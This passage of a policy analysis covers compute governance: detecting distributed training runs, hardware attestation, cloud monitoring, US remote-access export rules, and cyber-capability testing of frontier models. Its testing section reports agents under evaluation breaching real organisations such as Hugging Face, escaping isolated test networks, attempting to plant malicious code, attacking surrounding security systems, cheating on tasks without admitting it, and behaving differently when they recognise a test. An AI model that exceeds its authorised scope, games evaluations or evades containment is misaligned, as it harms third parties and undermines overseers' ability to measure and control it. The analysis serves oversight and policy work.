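A provider can fairly easily notice that chips in several of its own data centres are working on one model, since it runs the network and the accounts. When different companies own the data centres, each company has only part of the evidence. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that a provider might still notice a shared run from the amount of data its chips exchange with outside addresses, but describes this as difficult unless providers share information.

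Newer training methods weaken even that sign, because the sites need to exchange results less often. When INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet, its sites exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. The same paper concludes that splitting a run has become much more feasible, but that it remains uncertain how likely anyone is to try.

Splitting a training run is also a problem for governments that want to find data centres directly. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), nobody can hide a data centre big enough for the most advanced training, because its power use and size show up in grid data and satellite images. If a developer spread the same chips over sites too small to attract attention, officials would have to rely on network monitoring and people who visit the sites.

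The known examples are much smaller than the runs in the American rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that had pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Even with ten trillion tokens, a dense model of that size would need:

6 × 10^10 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^23 operations

This is less than a hundredth of 10^26. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if the methods keep improving, large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade. It also cites a more fundamental objection from Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so a government could control it only by controlling the whole infrastructure of distributed computing. He considers that unrealistic at best.

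*Governing Through the Cloud* is more optimistic. It predicts that each new generation of models will need about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would have to split the next run among more than ten providers to stay below it at each one, and few providers have enough chips to rent for a share that large. This argument works for a run of 10^27 operations, but a developer that needs only 1.5 × 10^26 could stay below the American threshold by splitting the run between two providers. As training becomes more efficient, smaller runs will produce more capable models.

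### Proofs built into the hardware

Some researchers would rather have the chips produce evidence that an inspector can check. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring chips to verify that large training runs follow the rules. Kimpson and colleagues group his scheme with others in which chips log their activity for later analysis, and they object that relying on such logs means trusting hardware that the operator controls.

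The readings in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment have the same difficulty. They are fairly safe when a cloud provider monitors a customer through the provider's own software, but a company that owns its chips could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore want a tamper-proof way to read the chip, a signature on every reading, and a check that the monitoring software is genuine. They also describe work by Monfared and colleagues (2026) on timing and memory measurements that remain informative when neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted.

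Some existing chips, including the H100, have a protected area that can certify the code it runs without revealing the code or data. A developer could use it to prove that it had run a particular safety test, or had left a certain dataset out of training. Officials could then learn something about the content of a training run, which they can't get from power and billing data. But the developer would have to cooperate, and *Governing Through the Cloud* noted in 2024 that nobody had fully tested these techniques in commercial use.

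In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go beyond reporting by proposing that governments be able to stop very large training runs worldwide. Their proposed tools are chips that need a licence to work, computing limits built into the hardware, and a registry that tracks chips from the factory. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready for use, particularly those that require changes to the chips. None of the 2026 experiments tested such controls.

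### The parts of a monitoring system

To carry out the cloud proposal, providers and the government would need much more than a classifier.

| Part | Does it exist? | Cost | Effect on customers' privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identities | Partly | $270,000 to $172 million a year for all providers, by BIS's estimate | Large if it covers every foreign customer, small if only the biggest |
| Metering across accounts and resellers | For single accounts | Low for one account, higher where ownership is unclear | Small if it records only totals |
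| Trigger based on bills | Providers have the data | Low | Small |
| Workload classifier | As an experiment | Almost no extra computing if it uses chip readings | Moderate, and greater with finer measurements |
| Human review | Providers already investigate fraud | Depends on the number of alarms | Moderate, since staff question customers about their work |
| Government portal | In the EU, for developers | Mostly security and upkeep | Large if someone breaks in |
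| Combined reports from several providers | As a proposal | Depends on how many customers it covers | Large |
| Staff and audit | In the EU, for developers | Mostly salaries | Depends on what auditors may read |

Identity checks can be thorough if they cover few customers. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on the owners of high-risk corporate clients, and *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests doing the same for the largest buyers of computing power. It would be far too expensive to check the small web hosting customers that the cloud proposal also covered in this way.

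A provider has to add up the chip-hours of every account that belongs to the same customer. Egan and Heim think existing fraud checks probably do part of this. It is harder with resellers, because the provider's bill lists only the reseller. If a reseller rents 20,000 chips, the bill doesn't show whether they go to 200 small companies or to one large developer. Traffic between the machines would help the provider tell, since 200 separate companies would have little reason to exchange data with each other constantly.

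How closely a provider should monitor depends partly on privacy. Rahman and Tajdari's readings reveal nothing directly about a customer's data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the work. More detailed monitoring can be impractical. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE, which distinguishes between uses of finished models with 87–93% accuracy but adds 1,200–5,300% to the computing time. Very fast power measurements add much less overhead, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights. A provider that stored such recordings would therefore hold some of its customers' confidential information.

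Someone has to decide what a classifier's alarm means. *Governing Through the Cloud* outlines a process in which the provider first asks the customer what it plans to do with the chips, then compares the answer with the classifier's result, and investigates if they disagree or the result is uncertain. In an unclear case, this process would take much longer than the 20 minutes BIS allowed for a report.

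The report then has to reach the government securely. BIS planned to collect developers' notices by email, so it would need something closer to the European Commission's EU SEND platform.

Combining reports from different providers is probably the hardest part to build. To notice a 10^26 run split equally among ten providers, someone has to compare each provider's list of customers with 7 million chip-hours, a tenth of what the whole run needs. Those lists would include every company that spends about €14 million with one provider, whether or not it trains models. If the providers exchange the lists, as Egan and Heim suggested, they learn about each other's customers. Sending the lists to the government would show officials how much computing power thousands of businesses might be buying. *Governing Through the Cloud* expresses hope for a technical way to match records without revealing them,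 but does not describe a working one.

Officials also have to act on the reports they receive and check that providers report honestly. The EU's 37 officials supervise developers, not cloud providers. The random case samples that the Center for AI Policy proposed would help with ordinary providers, but less with a company that trains models on its own chips and keeps its own records. A government-owned power meter would give inspectors independent evidence at such a company. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their method on real training runs with many chips, but don't yet have the equipment.

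## Do tests during and after training reveal a threatening model?

Tests can show that a model is able to carry out serious cyber attacks, sometimes before its developer has finished it, but they can't prove that a model is harmless. Testing also became dangerous in 2026, because several models acted against real organisations while a company or a government institute was testing them.

### How testers measure hacking ability

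The simplest cyber test is a single task called a capture-the-flag challenge. The tester hides a piece of text in a vulnerable system, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves the text. A computer can check the answer, so testers can run many of these tasks and repeat them for every new model. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It scored 68.6% in a comparison with another developer's model later that month, so a gap of a few points between two models probably means little.

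Each task tests only a few skills, but an attacker has to combine many of them over hours or days. AISI therefore also builds simulated networks. In its 32-step attack, the model starts with access to a company's network, explores it, and tries to take full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for this attack. It gave the best models ten attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

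In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model with a true success rate of 50% would finish three or fewer of ten attempts 17% of the time, and six or more 38% of the time. The two versions of Mythos Preview may therefore differ less than their results do. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which involves industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. The first version had got stuck in the ordinary office technology part of that network.

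The simulated company is easier to attack than many real ones. It has no security staff looking for intruders or common defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended companies once it has access to their network, but can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

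However, real attackers can make more attempts than a tester. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts. It would have a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test, but an attacker who used it once against each of 20 similar companies would have an 88% chance of taking over at least one.

In an expert red-team test, specialists have the model work on real software instead of a prepared exercise. This comes closest to a real attack and can reveal abilities that no automatic test covers. But one attempt can take more than a day, and the results are hard to compare between models.

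### Who can run the tests, and when

During training, developers save versions of a model's weights, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. An early checkpoint may lack an ability that the finished model has. AISI points out that its estimate of what the best models can do may change with a later version of the same model, even if no company has released anything new.

One round of tests is therefore not enough. In October 2024 AISI listed several occasions for testing a model, including when it beats the previous best on general tests (during training or after release), when the developer connects it to new tools or trains it further for a particular field, and when outsiders find new ways to draw out its abilities.

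An existing simulation is cheap to run. At the prices AISI has reported, ten long attempts at the 32-step attack cost about $850 with Anthropic's models. Access to the model is a bigger obstacle than cost.

The developer has the weights and can test the model whenever it likes. A cloud provider may have the same weights on its machines, but it has no right to run its customer's model, so it could test the model only after release, like any other user.

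A government institute needs the developer's consent or a legal power to test a model whose weights aren't public. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. The developers let it switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, which an ordinary user can't do. The European Commission can demand access, but only to models that fall under the AI Act. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, but only after its release, when attackers can use it too.

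### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI uses an internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, to decide which precautions a model needs. In cybersecurity it distinguishes a High level and, above it, a Critical one. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help;
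- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

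On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

OpenAI needed several kinds of test to decide. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Chrome's V8 software, but OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because Astra could have read about these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw but succeeded with a different one that it remembered. OpenAI then built a similar test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model at the High level. It also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

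OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, both widely used and well protected. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), they supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. Astra built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours, but the copy it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

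The system card also contains results from Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for hacking ability.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware | Irregular | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Long attack tasks solved at least once | Irregular | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average success rate on those long tasks | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
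| Breaking through software that isolates or filters a program | OpenAI | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Working out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four tries | OpenAI | 68.7% | 99.2% |

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the same figures for the 226 challenges and says they show Astra's largest improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts did see Astra defeat protected targets. OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" such systems but gives no number, so the classification is partly a matter of judgement. Given the same results, another company or a government might have kept Astra at High.

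A report that OpenAI filed before training could not have included any of these results. It could have given the size and dates of the run. If the run started after February, OpenAI could have added that one of its existing models was already High and that it expected the next to be more capable. Officials would have had good reason to prepare, but they could not have known which level Astra would reach. OpenAI itself did not suspect that Astra might be Critical until it had a model to test, and forecasts made before training are too rough to distinguish between neighbouring levels.

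Early notice could still help officials time their tests. If they knew when a large run was due to end, they could agree with the developer in advance on which checkpoints to test.

### Why a test usually shows the minimum a model can do

In its system card, OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model may later succeed at tasks it failed in the test if someone writes better instructions, connects it to better tools, trains it further, or lets it work for longer.

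The effect of letting models work longer is the easiest to measure. AISI tested leading models on seven benchmarks with different limits on computation, and raising the limit increased their success rates by up to 25%, according to The Decoder. Success rates rose most on cybersecurity and software tasks, and newer models improved more than older ones. Mythos Preview was still improving on the 32-step attack when it reached 100 million tokens.

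A low limit can therefore hide progress as well as ability. If a regulator tests every model with the same small amount of computation, a new model may look only slightly better than the last, even though an attacker with a large budget would find it far more useful. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI warns that the limit affects how fast the best models appear to improve. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting results at several limits.

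Safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is. If a model refuses a task, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have done the task. For this reason, AISI tests with the filters off, and OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra come from a version with fewer restrictions than most users get.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and could appear less capable or more obedient than it would be elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its tests of whether Astra respects rules.

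Scores can also be too high, as Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be. Cheating is one cause. AISI defines cheating as any action outside the scope of a task, such as exploiting a weakness in the test instead of solving the problem. Every model it checked tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder reports cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If a model appears to solve half of its tasks but cheated on a fifth of those, it solved only 40% of its tasks.

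This makes it hard to write performance thresholds into law, which the Center for Data Innovation wanted. A score has a clear legal meaning only if the rule also fixes the amount of computation, the tools, the state of the safeguards and the checks for cheating. The rule would also need new tests quite often. OpenAI has already retired two tests that it used to recognise the High level, because the latest models solve nearly everything in them. Egan and Heim's scheme is less exposed to this problem because experts could weigh several kinds of test together. However, they could not safely dismiss an alarm on the basis of one poor result.

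### When models under test acted against real organisations

During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably caused it.

According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has never named publicly and has since deactivated. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, as its test procedure required. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. OpenAI bases this view on tests it ran itself after the attack. In its August and September posts on Astra and the pause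 in training, OpenAI does not say when it told a government about the attack.

AISI had its own incident less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, while testing seven models on simulated networks with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

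The actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. Because AISI, a government body, was running the test, the government knew as soon as the tester did. AISI informed GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing its report, and also contacted others who were affected. The incident was public by August, and a press account on the website of Rep. Lieu's office covers it together with OpenAI's first warning about Astra.

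OpenAI has disclosed another case, in which its models reached the public internet during tests that Irregular had meant to isolate from it. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed breaches, on 30 July, and that the faulty tests went back to April.

These cases don't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. AISI stresses that it saw few events, under unusual conditions, and can't be certain when the agents understood that their targets were real. Some of its task instructions were also faulty, which led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But in other runs an agent went beyond the task even though it had the instructions it needed.

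After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. On 28 September, however, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests put the models in different situations, so both results may be correct. OpenAI had already warned in its system card that an absence of failures in its tests does not prove Astra is reliable in other settings.

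### Whether a duty that begins at release comes too late

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol before the attack on Hugging Face, so rules for released models could have applied to it. Those rules would not have covered the unnamed model, which no one outside the company had used. If the law requires a first report only at release, an unreleased model can attack someone before officials know it exists.

The danger can also arise during training. In reinforcement learning, a model often practises with tools, some of which can connect it to other computers. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every training run in which a model used tools. After the July attack, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models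 for two weeks and held back a larger run until 28 August.

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all tests in which the model uses tools. If staff receive a top-priority alert and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring increases the computation needed for this work by about 20%. A smaller developer might be reluctant to use that much extra computation unless the law required it.

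A notice before training comes too early to describe a model's abilities, and a report at release can come too late to prevent an attack. A government could also require developers to tell officials within a few days if their tests no longer rule out a serious level of hacking ability. This seems practical, since OpenAI published its first warning about Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion. It would also be more useful than incident reports alone, because the deadline for an incident report can begin only once someone has noticed the incident, which took OpenAI about a week.

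Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection applies here too, because a developer that must report what it finds has a reason not to test its models. The law could therefore require tests at fixed points, for example before a developer gives a new checkpoint access to the internet. OpenAI already requires models like Astra to pass a test of their conduct before its staff can use them.

More tests also create more opportunities for accidents, including at government institutes. AISI now intends to justify internet access for each test and to monitor agents as they work so that it can block dangerous actions. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Until such controls are in place, officials who ask for an early checkpoint take on some of the risk they want to measure.

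## Can developers train outside the rules' reach?

A developer can avoid most rules on training by renting chips where those rules don't apply. Chinese companies have rented American chips in other countries on a very large scale, though to get access to the chips, not to avoid reporting. In November 2026 the United States began to restrict these rentals with a rule that applies to the chips wherever they are, but it doesn't require anyone to report a training run.

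### Gaps in the 2024 proposals

The cloud proposal would have covered foreign cloud companies only if they resold American capacity, so it would not have bound a Malaysian company that rents out its own data centre. Feldgoise and Dohmen of CSET read the proposal as also excluding the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, so a customer might have avoided a report by signing with a provider's subsidiary in Singapore instead of its American parent.

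The developer proposal did not cover foreign developers abroad, and the EU's duty to notify covers them only if they plan to offer the model in Europe.

The remote-access rule works differently because it is part of American export controls. BIS can set conditions on advanced chips that still apply after the chips leave the country, no matter who owns them.

### How Chinese companies rented chips abroad

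The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to Chinese companies' operations in other countries, but the rules didn't clearly cover renting chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of American AI chips, according to the legal commentary *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026).

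Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, much of it to serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal report. It also cites an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access supplies 24% of China's AI computing power. About three quarters of that is in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report. Data centres there would therefore supply about 18% of China's total. Before the new rule, the think tank expected the share from all remote access to reach 31% by the end of 2027.

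Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, is one of the clearest cases. In 2025 it told potential investors that it would connect Chinese customers with advanced chips. By early 2026 it had about $2.5 billion in hardware, and ByteDance was a major customer. The Dubai-based operator Damac provides Alibaba with infrastructure in Malaysia for computing on Nvidia chips, according to a person familiar with the arrangement.

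American authorities spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, another Singapore cloud company, had passed the chips themselves to China. They put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist the week after the new rule, as HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its repeal

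The Biden administration had tried to close the gap with a worldwide system. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced new controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes the framework's three groups of countries. Companies in 18 allied countries could generally buy chips without a cap. Exports to China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. Most other countries each got an allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP).

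TPP measures a chip's peak speed, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × number of bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, but each operation has half the bits, so its TPP is the same. Measuring in TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity about precision in the 2024 cluster threshold.

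By this measure, a country's allocation equaled about 50,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in roughly two months.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS warned that supplying chips to cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies was a sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). But BIS offered no replacement for 18 months, and data centres that served Chinese customers multiplied in the meantime. It formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, as part of the remote-access rule.

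### What the remote-access rule requires

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

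According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS adds up the computing power that covered companies receive at one data centre or across "linked" ones, so ten Chinese customers with 80 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. Data centres are linked if they share work and resources as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

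A customer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies and stay below the threshold at each one. If it used all 7,000 for one training run, BIS could argue that this linked the data centres. But the rule depends on knowledge, and the operators might not know about each other.

Knowledge has the same meaning as in the cloud proposal, but the remote-access rule gives suppliers a much stronger reason to ask questions. A supplier is expected to:

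- find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies from listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them;
- keep this information so that it can show it to BIS;
- warn the data centre, if the sale needs no licence, that using the chips later for covered companies above the threshold would require one.

According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), if the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier is presumed to have knowledge unless it resolves the doubt. Under the cloud proposal, a provider that never looked at what its customers were doing might have had nothing to report.

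The ownership question is broader than the definition of a covered company. Suppose the investor who owns 30% of Jacaranda, the hypothetical Brazilian developer, were a company in Shanghai instead of Lisbon. Jacaranda would still be headquartered in Brazil and mostly owned by its founder. But the data centre's checks should reveal the Chinese shareholder, and the supplier would have to decide whether that shareholder had enough control to matter. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concludes that BIS appears to want suppliers to consider control as well as ownership when they identify a customer's ultimate parent.

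The duties continue after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a licence. BIS treats the new use as a transfer of the chips within the country, even though nobody has moved them.

The rule also covers companies that train models for others. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's explanation covers a data centre with a customer from an unlisted country if that customer trains models for a company from a listed country, helps to train them, or supplies models to it. If Jacaranda rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and trained a model for a client in Shenzhen, the data centre's supplier would need a licence if it had reason to know this. This part of the rule is the closest to the 2024 training reports. It requires suppliers to know about the business of their customers' customers, but not about what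 the model can do.

Data centres that already provide a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "significant volume", though the term probably includes anything above 12 million TPP. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions" and, according to the Wall Street Journal, risk fines, criminal charges or being added to the blacklist.

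Covered companies don't need a licence if they use the computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, and the supplier tells BIS about the arrangement. The exception doesn't cover systems that generate text, images or software. This limit could be hard to enforce, because Alibaba and ByteDance build advanced AI models as well as running online shops and social media. Detecting a training run wouldn't be enough to show that a company had broken the rule, because recommender systems also need training.

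BIS also requires licences for nearly all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports include the companies involved and their parents, the destination, any further users, and the type, TPP and number of the chips. Officials will learn from the reports where a training run could take place, but not whether anyone is planning one.

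BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

### How much training 12 million units allow

The threshold of 12 million TPP corresponds to about 758 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

At 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, these chips perform:

758 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations per second

A run of 10^26 operations would take them about ten and a half years. They would reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in just over a year, and would complete the 5.8 × 10^24 operations that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 in about seven and a half months. A Chinese company therefore needs more than the threshold amount to finish a large run within a few months.

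Many customers who aren't training anything will also exceed the threshold. At €2 per chip-hour, 758 chips cost about €13 million a year, which a company could easily spend on running a popular chatbot. Whether a licence is needed depends on who the customer is and how much capacity it gets, so a model that translates legal documents counts the same as one that finds software vulnerabilities.

The threshold also does little to stop attackers who run finished models. AISI's simulated network attacks were cheap to run, so a hacking group could do a lot of harm with far fewer than 758 chips.

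The remote-access rule and the cloud proposal cover different places. National Law Review points out that the remote-access rule doesn't apply to chips in an American data centre, because they haven't been exported. The table shows how each would treat a training run on 20,000 H100s that BIS considered large and potentially dangerous enough to report.

| Who trains, and where | Cloud proposal (never in force) | Remote-access rule |
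|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, at an American provider's data centre in the US | Provider reports the run | No licence |
| Chinese company, at an American provider's subsidiary in Malaysia | No report, as CSET reads it | Licence |
| Chinese company, at a Malaysian provider with its own chips | No report | Licence |
| Chinese company, on its own chips in China | No report | Not covered, though other controls apply to buying the chips |
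| Brazilian company, at a Malaysian provider with its own chips | No report | No licence for the rental, unless the company trains or supplies models for a company from a listed country |

Because BIS never finished the cloud proposal, a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States currently falls under neither.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

Lawyers disagree about whether BIS had the power to issue all of this. Cloud companies had understood for nearly twenty years that renting out computing power is not an export (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). BIS itself had advised that a provider of computing capacity was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

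BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it regulate remote access to controlled goods as well as exports of them. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, and senators from both parties sponsored their own version. The bill has not become law, and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then. WilmerHale infers that BIS supported the act because it thought it lacked the authority it now claims.

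BIS's best argument is that it is regulating the use of the hardware, not the computing service. It already restricted exports of chips for particular uses, so its authority to require a licence for a new shipment seems fairly secure. The duty on a foreign company whose chips are already installed is easier to challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

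In an even more disputed claim, BIS says that its 2023 restriction on exports "for an entity" from a listed country always covered data centres where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. On this reading, a data centre with 500 H100s that rents 300 of them to a Chinese company could violate the 2023 restriction, even though 300 chips are far below the new threshold. A data centre with 10,000 chips that rents 1,000 to the same company would fall only under the new rule.

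BIS urges companies that broke the 2023 restriction to report themselves. National Law Review calls this a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about earlier arrangements as contestable. A company that followed BIS's earlier advice would have reason to object.

It is also unusual for other parts of the government to write a BIS rule. BIS has to enforce this one, but its announcement stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

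### Where the training could go instead

The rentals in Southeast Asia support Feldgoise and Dohmen's warning that customers will move to providers a rule doesn't cover. They also show that Chinese companies wanted American chips enough to go abroad to use them. The remote-access rule makes such moves harder because it applies in every foreign country, but Chinese companies can still train at home.

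The research firm SemiAnalysis expects some developers to train in China and use overseas data centres mainly for running finished models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the firm's post. Training would then move to the country where American officials can see the least of it. Egan and Heim argued for monitoring rentals instead of banning them on the grounds that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, which nobody can do with chips in China.

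The United States also allows some chips to be sold directly to China. In January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began considering licences for certain less powerful chips case by case. HeadTopics reports that, according to licensing data from a House committee, the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026. If all of them were as fast as an H100, that would be about 30 times the number needed for a training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. But some of the approved chips may have been slower, and they may not all have arrived.

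Chip smuggling is another route. The Institute for Progress estimates that it supplies about 22% of China's AI computing power, nearly as much as remote access. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that some small operators with only Chinese customers might now find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China than to look for other business.

BIS had only eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 but expects to have 20 by the end of 2026. Officers who visit also need to check the machines carefully. According to an American indictment, an officer who went to verify a company's servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse in December 2025 saw only dummies with stickers taken from genuine machines. The indictment alleges that the company had sent servers costing at least $510 million to China.

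Chinese companies could also switch to Chinese chips. In 2025 BIS warned that anyone who uses Huawei's Ascend AI chips risks violating American export rules, but it has little power over a Chinese company that uses them in China. If the Institute for Progress's estimates of remote access and smuggling are right, just over half of China's AI computing power already comes from other sources, including both lawfully imported and Chinese chips. Because it includes both, that figure doesn't show how quickly domestic chips could replace the rest.

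Supporters of the remote-access rule can argue that an incomplete ban can still slow Chinese developers down. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, thinks even half-hearted enforcement would make a large difference. But while the rule may delay some models, it may also leave the United States knowing less about the ones that Chinese companies train.

Southeast Asian operators have borne most of the first losses from the remote-access rule. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after BIS issued the rule. Damac's Malaysian arm gave up a $49 million land deal the day after the rule took effect.

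American companies might benefit, because operators that lose Chinese customers may cut prices to attract others. Aolani wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. It is too early to tell whether American companies will replace the lost Chinese customers, or how many sales Nvidia will lose.

### What other countries could add

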